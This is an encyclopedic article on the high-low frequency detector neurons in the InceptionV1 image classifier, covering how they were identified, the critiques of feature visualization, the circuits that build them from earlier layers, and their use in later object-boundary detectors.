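# "High-Low Frequency Detectors" (Schubert et al., 2021): a family of boundary-sensing neurons in an image classifier

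## How the neurons were found and what they respond to

High-low frequency detectors are a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an artificial neural network that classifies photographs. Each one fires when a small region of an image has fine detail on one side and smooth or blurred content on the other, such as the edge of a sharply focused bird against a blurred hedge. Schubert, Voss and colleagues gave the main account of them in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, published in the online journal Distill on 27 January 2021. Nobody had predicted these neurons, so they were a useful test of whether researchers who hope to explain neural networks part by part could understand a part they had not been looking for.

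### The network and the plan to study it

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network, also called GoogLeNet, which set a new state of the art in that year's ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Training on it adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network assigns photographs to the right categories. The training specifies only the final answer, so any intermediate patterns the network comes to detect are a by-product.

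InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, built in layers. At each position in the image, a neuron multiplies each value in a small window of the previous layer by a weight, then sums the products and adds a constant. If the total is negative, the neuron outputs zero. The neuron uses the same weights at every position, so it detects the same pattern across the whole image, and its output is a map of where that pattern occurs. (Other authors call such a neuron a channel, a unit or a feature map.) The part of the image that can affect a neuron at a given position is its receptive field, which is larger in later layers.

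The first five layers are conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b. Together they have 1,056 neurons. Mixed3a has 256 of these, each with a map of 28 by 28 positions. Neurons in the earliest layers respond mostly to edges and colour contrasts. By conv2d2, some neurons respond to lines, tiny curves and simple textures.

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness or colour changes across an image, formally as the number of cycles of a wave pattern per unit of distance. If someone in a herringbone jacket stands in front of a plain painted wall, the jacket has a high spatial frequency because it alternates between light and dark every few millimetres. The wall has a low spatial frequency because its brightness hardly changes. Blurring the jacket would lower its spatial frequency, because blur removes the finest alternations first.

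The Circuits project, which began with a team at the AI company OpenAI, studied a single neural network, InceptionV1, neuron by neuron. Most research on interpretability, the effort to explain what happens inside neural networks, instead looks for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. InceptionV1 has roughly 10,000 neurons, a daunting number but few enough for a group to study. Chris Olah made the first attempts to explain neurons through their weights in 2018, and set out to think at least briefly about every neuron in the network. On 10 March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, which presented the project's programme as three claims that they called speculative: networks consist of features that people can understand; weights connect these features into circuits that are also understandable; and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

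### Fifteen neurons that nobody had predicted

The survey of the early layers found fifteen neurons in mixed3a, about six percent of that layer, that seemed to fire where fine texture on one side of the receptive field met smooth or coarse content on the other. Olah first identified them as a research direction, and Ludwig Schubert carried out the detailed analysis. Olah and colleagues write that these neurons "initially confused" the team, though in retrospect they found them simple and elegant. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk at the 2020 computer vision conference CVPR, Olah presented them as an example of neurons that are mysterious at first but turn out to be meaningful. By then the team thought it understood about 3,000 of the network's neurons quite well, with about 80 percent coverage in early vision.

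High-low frequency detectors were puzzling in ways that curve detectors, the project's other early example, were not. Neuroscientists had already found neurons in the visual cortex of animals that respond to curves, but not ones that respond to frequency differences. It is also easy to imagine how a network could build a curve detector from edge detectors and to guess why later layers would use one, but neither is easy for a detector of frequency differences.

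This contrast matters because researchers might succeed only with features they could have guessed. If so, their successes would reveal little about the rest of the network, which might work in ways that have no counterpart in human intuition. Schubert and colleagues offer the high-low neurons as a counterexample, but claim only that one can understand "at least somewhat unintuitive features". The modest wording is right, because a single family shows that an unexpected feature can be understood, but not how many others could be. This feature is also fairly intuitive, once explained, to anyone who has used a camera with a shallow depth of field.

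The counterexample works only if the description of the neurons is correct. The researchers arrived at that description by looking at pictures, and people can see patterns in pictures that aren't there. Schubert and colleagues therefore checked it with three tests of the neurons' function before examining how earlier layers build the neurons and how later layers use them.

### Feature visualization

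A feature visualization is an image that a computer produces to make one chosen neuron fire as strongly as possible. The procedure starts from random noise. For each pixel, the computer calculates how much a slight change would raise or lower the neuron's activation f(x), then nudges the whole image in the direction that raises it:

x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

Here x is the image and η is a small step size. Repeating the update many times turns the noise into a picture of what activates the neuron most strongly. The pictures for the high-low neurons all show high-frequency patterns on one side and low-frequency patterns on the other.

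One picture may show only one of several things that excite a neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, dealt with this by optimizing a batch of images together and adding a "diversity term" that rewards differences among them. They give each image a Gram matrix G, a table of which neurons in a layer tend to fire together. The term is C = −Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b), summed over all pairs of different images a and b, where cos measures how similar two tables are. Raising C makes the images differ in style, while each must still excite the target neuron. Schubert and colleagues applied a diversity objective to one detector, number 136 in mixed3a. The resulting images varied in other ways, but all kept the frequency contrast. They take this as reasonable evidence that the neuron has no second, unrelated trigger. Some other patterns also formed along the boundary, and they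 attribute these to parts of the image that probably lie outside the neuron's effective receptive field.

In a photograph, whatever excites a neuron appears alongside the things that usually accompany it. Schubert and colleagues argue that a feature visualization "establishes a causal link", since every pixel that differs from the initial noise changed because the change made the neuron fire more.

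That account is slightly simplified. Without constraints, the procedure tends to produce an image full of meaningless high-frequency noise that still excites the neuron, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert showed. Practitioners therefore add regularizers, extra rules that favour more natural-looking images, and these rules partly determine some of the pixels. The problem is worse than usual for high-low neurons, because fine pattern is both half of what they supposedly detect and the method's typical artefact. One common remedy, penalizing high frequencies, suppresses genuine fine detail along with the noise. The pictures still support the interpretation because they are lopsided, and there is no obvious reason why an artefact of the optimization would fill one side of an image and leave the other smooth.

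A more general limitation is that feature visualization finds a stimulus that activates a neuron more strongly than anything in its normal input. Cammarata and colleagues point out in *Curve Detectors*, a companion article from the same project, that a neuron could behave quite differently at ordinary levels of activation, or respond weakly to a second class of images that this extreme stimulus doesn't reveal.

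### Dataset examples

For the second test, Schubert and colleagues searched the photographs in the ImageNet training set for the regions that made neuron 136 fire most strongly. Many of these regions show a textured object in focus against a blurred background: the latticework of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, the rubber dots on the pointing stick of a ThinkPad laptop.

The neuron also fired at two changes of frequency that were not boundaries between objects. One was on an MP3 player, where the brushed metal of the case meets the shiny screen, and the other was the text of a watermark laid over a picture. These examples matter because the microphones and hummingbirds alone could reasonably have suggested that the neuron detects the edges of objects. Schubert and colleagues conclude that high-low frequency detectors are not the same as boundary detectors, though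 they often fire at boundaries and, as a later section explains, help to build neurons that do detect them.

Photographs, unlike optimized images, leave it unclear what the neuron is responding to, because its response to an image region is a single number. For example, many of the images that most excite one of the curve neurons studied by Cammarata and colleagues are clocks, so a careless observer might call it a clock detector. The likely mistake with high-low neurons is to think they detect differences in colour or brightness, which often accompany a change of focus.

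The strongest examples are also a narrow sample of what a neuron responds to. For the curve neuron, Nick Cammarata hand-labelled more than 800 images from across the whole range of its activation, without seeing the neuron's response. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55 percent of the neuron's expected output, and Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. Schubert and colleagues report no such survey for the high-low neurons, so it is less certain how those neurons respond to photographs that excite them only moderately.

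### Synthetic tuning curves

The third test used tuning curves, a method from neuroscience. A tuning curve plots a neuron's response as one property of the stimulus, such as its orientation, varies. Olah and colleagues credit Brian Wandell with pressing them in 2019 about their failure to use tuning curves and the importance of studying neurons in families.

Schubert and colleagues generated artificial images in which a fine pattern met a coarse one. They rotated the whole arrangement through a full circle and varied the ratio between the two frequencies, because nobody knew in advance how large the difference had to be for the neurons to respond. Varying the ratio also let them check whether the results for orientation held across different ratios. They then plotted each neuron's response to every combination of orientation and ratio.

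Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the ranges covered all 360 degrees. The family needs the full circle because a high-low neuron distinguishes which side of the boundary has the finer texture, a property known as polarity. A detector that registered only the line between two textures would respond the same way after half a turn, since a vertical line rotated by 180 degrees is still vertical. Rotating the image changes which neuron fires, and this relation between rotated copies of one feature is called rotational equivariance. The pattern across neurons makes the description harder to dismiss as a coincidence, because a misreading of one neuron would have to recur, suitably rotated, in the others.

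Artificial images contain none of the objects that clutter photographs, but they test only what the experimenter thought to vary. Schubert and colleagues designed theirs around the hypothesis under test, so they could have missed an additional trigger, such as a particular colour combination. The responses may also be less steady than a smooth response curve suggests. When Cammarata and colleagues drew artificial curves, barely perceptible changes in the drawing sometimes shifted a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. They describe this fragility as a general problem across families of neurons, visible as early as conv2d1.

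### How far to trust feature visualization

Of the three methods, feature visualization has drawn by far the most criticism, much of it based on InceptionV1 itself.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues measured how well feature visualizations help people predict what excites a neuron (*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, 2020). They showed participants reference images for a neuron and asked which of two new photographs would also excite it strongly. Participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with feature visualizations and 92 percent with ordinary photographs that excite the neuron, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also answered faster with the photographs. The advantage of photographs held across most layers, and for both experts and lay people.

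In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the claim that feature visualizations show what causes a neuron to fire. Someone who knows the cause should be able to predict what happens when part of the image is hidden. So they covered a square patch of a photograph in one of two places and asked participants which version would excite the neuron more. Participants scored 68 percent with feature visualizations, 66 to 67 percent with the alternatives, which included plain photographs, and 60 percent with no reference images, so feature visualizations gave no real advantage over the alternatives.

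These experiments measure what viewers learn from the pictures, not whether a particular description of a neuron is true. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) shows a trial, from a later study of similar design, that a participant can solve by ruling out the images that don't activate the neuron, without being able to say what the neuron detects. High scores in such tests may therefore overstate understanding.

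*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) makes the most fundamental criticism of feature visualization. It first shows that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualizations mislead while its behaviour on ordinary images stays almost the same. Nobody suspects tampering in InceptionV1, so the paper's next result is more relevant here. If a visualization of "cat" shows which features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in each layer as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of InceptionV1, however, the activations for visualizations were about as different from those for photographs of the same class as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the final third.

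Geirhos and colleagues ran this check on neurons in the last layer because each of those stands for one category, so the correct answer is known. A mixed3a neuron has only three convolutional layers before it, so the result may or may not hold there.

They also proved a limit on how well one can predict a neuron's response to a new image from the images that excite it most and least and its responses to those two. For neural networks in general, no method using only this information can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint between the two responses. They advise using feature visualization for exploring rather than confirming, and always alongside other methods.

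A further objection, from *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026), is that an image that maximizes a neuron's activation leaves out whatever suppresses it. It is especially apt for high-low neurons because the smooth half of their visualizations is ambiguous. Smoothness might excite the neuron, or fine texture on that side might inhibit it, and the image would look much the same. Hesse and colleagues suggest also producing the image that minimizes the activation. For high-low neurons, the weights from earlier layers resolve this ambiguity, as the next section explains.

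The method is still in use and still has unsolved problems. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) repeats the claim that optimization separates causes from correlates. *VITAL* (2025) offers cleaner images than older techniques, many of which produce highly repetitive patterns, but acknowledges that no method is flawless. According to *LINE* (2026), the standard gradient-based procedures often exploit artefacts and produce visual noise, while *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-made regularizers can introduce their own biases. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), researchers applied the technique to a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain region known to respond to faces, repeated runs produced face-like images, but the image with the highest activation was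 not clearly the most face-like. The researchers therefore caution against inferring what a region encodes from the images that activate it most.

Olah and colleagues gave their answer in March 2020, before most of this criticism appeared. In addition to feature visualization, they listed six other lines of evidence for curve detectors: dataset examples, synthetic images, the way the response passes from one neuron to the next as an image rotates, the weights that build the neuron, its use by later layers, and a version of the circuit with every weight set by hand. They wrote that all seven methods would work for high-low neurons with some adjustment. They conceded that even if all seven agreed, a neuron might still respond to some other, rare stimulus.

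This answer is mostly convincing for the high-low neurons. The three tests of function fail in different ways. Optimized images can be unnatural, photographs can mislead through correlation, and artificial stimuli can be too narrow. A wrong description would have to pass all three tests despite these differences. Their agreement also meets the advice that Geirhos and colleagues later gave. However, the tests cover weak responses poorly. The visualizations and published photographs show only what activates the neurons strongly, and the tuning curves include weaker responses only along the two axes that the experimenters chose. The tests provide good evidence that these neurons respond strongly to directional changes in spatial frequency, but less evidence about what else in ordinary photographs activates them weakly.

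## How the neurons are built from earlier layers

A mixed3a neuron receives only the outputs of earlier neurons, so its sensitivity to a frequency boundary must come from what those neurons respond to and from the weight it gives each of them at each position. A positive weight excites the neuron and a negative weight inhibits it. Schubert and colleagues began by asking whether a detector inherits its orientation from earlier neurons or whether the orientation first arises in the detector's own weights.

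Under the paper's equivariant→equivariant hypothesis, conv2d2 already contains neurons that respond to a change of frequency in a particular direction. In the extreme case, a high-low neuron would simply pass on the output of one of these neurons. Curve detectors follow a milder version of this scheme, in which small early detectors feed larger and more refined ones. Edge detectors also draw on oriented neurons, namely simple Gabor filters, which respond to light and dark stripes at one angle.

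Under the invariant→equivariant hypothesis, neurons in conv2d2 respond to fine or coarse texture at any angle, and none resembles a high-low frequency detector. The detector's direction would come only from its weights, which are higher for fine texture on one side and for coarse texture on the other.

### The same two groups of inputs

The weights from one conv2d2 neuron to the detector mixed3a 110 form a small grid, with one weight for each position in the detector's window. Most of these grids fall roughly into two kinds. Some conv2d2 neurons excite the detector when they fire on the left of its window and inhibit it when they fire on the right, while others do the opposite. The other detectors in the family have the same two kinds of grid, rotated to different angles.

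The same conv2d2 neurons made up the two groups for every detector, which surprised Schubert and colleagues. One group appeared to respond to high-frequency textures in general and the other to low-frequency ones. The invariant→equivariant hypothesis predicts that the detectors will share neurons in this way. If they had inherited their orientations from earlier neurons, a detector for left-right boundaries and one for up-down boundaries should have drawn on different neurons.

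*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) showed that earlier curve detectors excite later ones of the same orientation and inhibit those of the opposite orientation. Later curve detectors therefore differ from one another in both their inputs and the spatial pattern of their weights. High-low frequency detectors share the same inputs and differ only in how the spatial pattern of their weights is rotated.

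The weights also show that, in the smooth half of a feature visualization, smooth content excites the neuron and fine texture inhibits it. On that side, the low-frequency inputs have positive weights and the high-frequency inputs have negative ones.

### Expanded weights

A bottleneck layer sits between conv2d2 and the detectors. It is a 1×1 convolution that combines the conv2d2 neurons at each position into a smaller number of neurons. A 3×3 convolution then combines the bottleneck's outputs from neighbouring positions. The bottleneck reduces the computation needed for the 3×3 step, but it packs so much information into few neurons that many of them become polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss et al., 2021) therefore recommends skipping such layers by using expanded weights, which are the result of multiplying the weights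 of successive layers.

Let U(i, b) be the weight from conv2d2 neuron i to bottleneck neuron b, and V(p, b, d) the weight from b, at position p in the window, to detector d. The expanded weight adds up every route from i to d:

W(p, i, d) = Σ_b V(p, b, d) · U(i, b)

The researchers compute W as a gradient, the rate at which the detector's output changes as an earlier neuron's output changes. They first ignore each non-linear operation or replace it with the closest linear one. They use the same method to relate the detector to neurons in conv2d1, one layer further back.

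The main operation Schubert and colleagues leave out is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns a negative total into zero. They concede that the linear version is not a great approximation of how the network behaves, but they consider it a reasonable guide to counterfactual influence, meaning how an earlier neuron would affect a detector if the neurons between them had fired.

### Separating "what" from "where"

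To check that the two groups were real, and to describe them more simply, the researchers approximated the whole array of expanded weights with two terms:

W(p, i, d) ≈ S_HF(p, d) · C_HF(i) + S_LF(p, d) · C_LF(i)

C_HF lists how much each earlier neuron contributes to a combined high-frequency signal, the HF-factor. C_LF does the same for a low-frequency signal, the LF-factor. S_HF and S_LF describe where in its window each detector gives these signals positive or negative weight. The technique is called one-sided non-negative matrix factorization because only the entries of C must be non-negative.

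W contains 10,368 numbers for nine positions, the 192 neurons of conv2d2 and the six detectors in the published analysis. The two factors contain only 492, with 384 describing the combinations of earlier neurons and 108 describing the spatial patterns.

The five leading entries of C for each factor are as follows.

| Earlier layer and factor | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
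| conv2d2, HF-factor | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| conv2d2, LF-factor | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| conv2d1, HF-factor | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| conv2d1, LF-factor | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The numbers are mainly useful for comparisons within a row, because doubling every entry of C and halving every entry of S leaves their product unchanged. The higher numbers for the HF-factor therefore don't show that fine texture matters more. In conv2d2, the fifth neuron contributes 59 percent as much as the first to the HF-factor and 77 percent as much to the LF-factor. The low-frequency signal thus comes more evenly from its leading neurons, though no single neuron dominates either factor.

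A factor is a weighted sum of neurons, so the researchers could produce a feature visualization for it as they would for a single neuron. The visualizations showed generic fine texture for the HF-factor and generic coarse texture for the LF-factor. These images could still be misleading, because a factor might respond to one specific fine pattern and not to fine texture in general.

Schubert et al. measured the factors' responses to artificial images with only one frequency each, at wavelengths from the full width of the image down to a tenth of it, and rotated each image to test different orientations. The responses depended on frequency and hardly at all on orientation. The small differences between orientations may reflect the images themselves, which were made of cosine waves at right angles and so did not look exactly the same after every rotation. Averaged over all orientations, the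 HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones.

The spatial patterns turned out to be nearly mirror images in sign. Wherever the HF-factor excites a detector, the LF-factor inhibits it, and the reverse. If the symmetry were perfect, S_LF would equal −S_HF and the approximation would shrink to a single term:

W(p, i, d) ≈ S_HF(p, d) · [C_HF(i) − C_LF(i)]

Each detector would then compare two places on a single scale from coarse to fine. Part of this result comes from the method, because C cannot contain negative numbers and the factorization therefore has to split such a scale into two halves, whatever the scale measures. The formula also assigns the same two combinations of inputs to every detector, so the sharing is informative only if the approximation is close. Schubert and colleagues do not report how close it is. The better evidence for sharing is that they had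 already seen the shared groups in the weights before factorizing them. The mathematics also does not require one half to respond to fine texture and the other to coarse.

### A worked example

A small example shows how this arrangement produces a detector. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from InceptionV1, although Schubert and colleagues did notice a similar 1-2-1 pattern in the real weights. Suppose that a detector gives the HF-factor these weights in a 3×3 window:

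| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Centre | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Bottom | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The LF-factor's weights are the negatives of the HF-factor's weights. Suppose also that the HF-factor is 1 where the image has fine detail and 0 elsewhere, and the LF-factor is 1 where the image is smooth and 0 elsewhere.

With fine detail in the left column and smooth content in the right, the HF-factor contributes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The LF-factor is active on the right, where its weights are also 1, 2 and 1, and contributes another 4. The middle column has no effect because its weights are zero. Other arrangements give lower totals:

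| Content of the window | From HF | From LF | Total | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine on the left, smooth on the right | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Smooth on the left, fine on the right | −4 | −4 | −8 | 0 |
| Fine everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine at the top, smooth at the bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Uniform texture gives zero because the weights on the two sides cancel, and a change from top to bottom gives zero because the weights in every row cancel. The ReLU makes the detector sensitive to polarity. Without it, the reversed boundary would produce an equally large negative response. Fine texture beside a region that activates neither factor would score 4, half the maximum.

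The Sobel filter, a standard tool for finding edges in digital images, applies the same 1-2-1 weights to brightness. A high-low neuron in effect detects edges in the fineness of texture.

Rotating the grid produces the rest of the family. A quarter turn clockwise changes the rows for the HF-factor to (1, 2, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, −2, −1), giving a detector for fine detail above smooth content. An eighth of a turn gives the rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2). This diagonal detector scores 8 for fine detail in the top left corner and smooth content in the bottom right, but still scores 6 for the original left-right boundary. Each detector therefore responds over a range of angles that overlaps with those of its neighbours, as the tuning curves show for the real neurons.

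Olah and colleagues relate such families to the definition of equivariance in group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. A function f is equivariant if

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

for every transformation g in a set. Here x is the image and f(x) lists the activation of each detector. On the left, g rotates the image, and on the right it moves the activations to the neurons with the correspondingly rotated orientations. Real families satisfy the equation only approximately, and some have gaps where a rotated copy is missing.

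Nothing in InceptionV1's architecture requires rotated copies, so the network has to learn each orientation separately. Its neurons that detect a boundary between colour and black and white are built in the same way. Olah and colleagues traced them to a general colour factor and a black-and-white factor in similarly rotating arrangements. They also trained a network with half its neurons forced to come in sixteen rotated copies. It classified images very badly because they hadn't tried to tune it, but it learned analogues of several InceptionV1 families, including curve and boundary detectors. Rotated copies recur across families, so a researcher who finds one high-low neuron has good reason to look for others.

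### Where the account is incomplete

Ignoring the ReLU can hide a strong influence. For example, a later neuron might add the outputs of the detector in the worked example and its opposite. At a boundary with fine detail on the left, the first detector outputs 8 and its opposite outputs 0, so the later neuron receives 8. A calculation that ignores the ReLU gives −8 for the opposite detector and a total of 0.

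Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in InceptionV1. The neuron conv2d2 89 strongly affects the high-low detectors that feed mixed3b 345, a neuron sensitive to boundaries of either polarity, but the expanded weights from conv2d2 89 to mixed3b 345 are close to zero. The analysis of the high-low detectors themselves is less prone to this problem because it treats each polarity separately and stops before the outputs of the two polarities merge, though the bottleneck between conv2d2 and mixed3a also has a ReLU.

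Schubert and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck may also partly explain why the two factors are so clean in InceptionV1. The expanded-weight formula already expresses W as a sum of products, each with one spatial term and one term for the earlier neuron, and the factorization has the same form. The bottleneck is probably not the whole explanation. It has 96 neurons in the design by Szegedy and colleagues, which allows many more than two combinations, and similar factors appear in other networks without the bottleneck, as a later section describes.

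The HF-factor and some of its components, such as conv2d2 123, respond slightly to bright greens and magentas as well as to high frequencies. This may explain why the feature visualizations have only those colours on their high-frequency side. Colour could therefore contribute a little to a detector's response.

The neuron conv2d2 181 is an exception that seems to fit the rejected hypothesis. It detects contrasts between textures, so it already has a spatial structure that a high-low neuron could reuse. If mixed3a 70 did reuse it, the weights between them should form a solid positive stripe down the middle of the window, where the boundary lies. Instead, they follow the same pattern as the weights from other high-frequency inputs, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. Schubert and colleagues suggest that conv2d2 181 may simply fire more strongly for high-frequency patterns. This is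 plausible, though the possible bias could also reflect a small equivariant→equivariant contribution.

There are also many small weights besides these individual cases. Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much of a network's behaviour depends on such weights, and studying only the largest weights or a few factors leaves most of the small ones unexamined. The evidence therefore supports the two-factor circuit as the main mechanism, but not as a complete description of what affects the detectors.

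### Neurons or combinations of neurons

Each high-low frequency detector is a single neuron, but the components described here are combinations of neurons in earlier layers. In *Zoom In*, which introduced the Circuits project, Olah and colleagues wrote that individual neurons were often the most helpful to discuss, but that combinations sometimes worked better, especially where neurons were polysemantic.

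Combining neurons into factors has drawbacks. Voss and colleagues point out that a factor can be polysemantic, and that calculations with factors are complicated because the ReLU acts on neurons rather than factors. Separate factors for every neuron would also make the network as a whole hard to describe. The high-low family largely avoids this last problem because all its members share one pair of factors.

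Later researchers looked for combinations more systematically. They were responding to the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the five early layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that learns to approximate a layer's activations x at one image position as

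x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i

where b is a constant, each d_i is a combination of neurons, and f_i(x) is the strength of that combination. Training penalizes these strengths, so only a few combinations are active at once. The factorization of the high-low detectors groups neurons by their weights, whereas an autoencoder groups them by how they fire on photographs.

Gorton found curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covered. The method also separated neurons that seemed to mix several features. One boundary neuron, mixed3b 376, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. In conv2d1, neuron 44 split into detectors for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and Gabor-like patterns. If neurons that early are mixtures, a list of the neurons in a factor may not show everything the factor responds to. Gorton described the work as a very early report based on examples.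 Mixed3a and mixed3b run convolutions of several sizes in parallel branches, and Gorton analysed only one branch of each. Later experiments showed that features spread across branches much more than Gorton had assumed.

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) studied the later layers mixed4a to mixed4e with a sparse autoencoder that keeps exactly 32 features active. Many features drew heavily on one branch. For example, colour features relied on a 1×1 branch in mixed4d, and animal features often relied on the 5×5 branches.

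In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the high-low article who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's late layers result from architectural problems and weak tools rather than superposition. In versions retrained with later architectural improvements, but with the same size and data, 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata extends the argument to language models, estimating that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, counting positive and negative activations separately, have one main job. Cammarata presents the overall thesis as a working hypothesis.

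The follow-up evidence is mixed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the expert layers of another Qwen model and raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent, though they acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons for each word or word fragment, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

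The HF-factor is compatible with either side of this dispute. Several neurons that each respond to some kind of fine texture can be understandable individually, and a detector that adds them up generalizes over them without requiring superposition. The HF-factor would be a problem for Cammarata's view only if the individual conv2d2 neurons made no sense until combined, but the two groups were recognizable before the factorization.

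A neuron's effects can also clarify its role when the inputs that activate it do not. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study of language models published by the AI company Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In one model, for instance, the same neuron promotes the name "John" both when the answer is the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. In InceptionV1, for example, the inputs that activate conv2d2 181 suggest that it detects texture contrasts, but its weights to mixed3a 70 show that mixed3a 70 uses it mainly as a signal of fine texture.

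## How later layers use them to find object boundaries

A change from fine to coarse texture does little by itself to distinguish a hummingbird from a microphone, so training favours detecting it only if later layers can use it. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, the next layer, mixed3b, uses this feature mainly in object boundary detectors, which respond where one object meets another or where the foreground meets the background.

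### Why a change of frequency suggests a boundary

Spatial frequency can change at the edge of an object because of the camera or because of the materials. A lens brings only one distance into sharp focus. Light from a point at any other distance spreads into a small disc on the sensor, with width

c = A · f/(s − f) · |d − s|/d

Here A is the width of the lens opening, f the focal length, s the distance in focus and d the distance of the point. Suppose a camera with a 50 mm lens, a 25 mm opening and a sensor 36 mm wide is focused on a bird two metres away. A hedge ten metres away produces discs about 0.5 mm wide, or about three pixels once the photograph is shrunk to InceptionV1's input width of 224 pixels. This blur removes the finest texture in the hedge, while the bird's feathers stay sharp. A twig 20 cm behind the bird produces discs only a third of a pixel wide, so blur does not separate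 it from the bird. A phone camera with the same field of view and an opening a tenth as wide would produce about a tenth as much blur, and even the hedge would look sharp.

Materials such as fur and a painted wall differ in texture even when everything is in focus. This cue works at any distance and with any lens, but it is less specific to object boundaries than a change in blur, because one object often contains several materials. On the MP3 player that excites neuron 136, for example, the border between case and screen lies inside the player's outline. An abrupt change in blur usually comes from an abrupt change in distance, which is less common within a single solid object.

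The blur account goes back to *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues suggested that the detectors were one of several heuristics for finding boundaries, "especially when the background is out of focus". Schubert and colleagues add photographs of sharp objects against blurred backgrounds, and note that photographers call the look of out-of-focus areas bokeh. Blur can also be a depth cue in virtual reality. This makes the account plausible, but neither article measures how often a change of frequency in ImageNet coincides with an object's edge, or how many of those changes come from blur rather than material.

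In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained another image classifier, ResNet-18, on a tenth of ImageNet. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to recognize photographs that strongly activate InceptionV1's high-low neurons. The training images that most influenced the probe included pomegranate seeds on a flat background and fur against a smooth one, contrasts that either cause could produce.

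Konz and colleagues had to keep only the top 0.001 percent of images by activation to get photographs that clearly showed a change of frequency. This is a reason for caution about the blur argument, because mixed3b also receives the detectors' moderate responses, and the photographs that produce those may show the change much less clearly.

### The connections to mixed3b

To find the neurons that depend most on the high-low family, Schubert and colleagues ranked mixed3b neurons by the L2 norm of their weights from all the detectors. For a mixed3b neuron j, this is

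‖w_j‖ = √( Σ_d Σ_p W(p, d, j)² )

where W(p, d, j) is the weight from detector d at position p. Squaring removes the sign, so a neuron that the detectors strongly inhibit ranks as high as one they strongly excite.

Only eight of the twenty neurons that the high-low family connects to most strongly take part in some kind of boundary detection, though Schubert and colleagues call this "by far the primary downstream contribution". The detectors also help detect bumps, divots, and line-like and curve-like shapes, and they feed into at least one texture neuron and one pattern neuron. Mixed3b 365 responds to an hourglass shape. Mixed3b 276 is a centre-surround neuron, which compares the texture in the middle of its receptive field with the texture around it. It also relies heavily on earlier centre-surround and texture neurons.

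The article does not give the proportion of boundary neurons among all 480 in mixed3b, which would make the figure of eight out of twenty more informative. The ranking also depends on an arbitrary scale. Doubling every weight into a mixed3b neuron, along with its constant, and halving every weight out of it would not change how the network classifies any photograph, but it would double the neuron's norm and move it up the ranking. Dividing each norm by the norm of all the neuron's incoming weights would remove this problem.

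The individual circuits are better evidence. The clearest example is the circuit for mixed3b 345, a neuron that detects vertical boundaries. Edge detectors, colour-contrast detectors, neurons that respond to the ends of lines, and high-low frequency detectors all excite it. The positive weights from the high-low frequency detectors lie along a vertical line, where the boundary would be. Edge detectors supply some of the strongest weights to object boundary detectors, but an edge detector alone would also respond to a stripe on a shirt.

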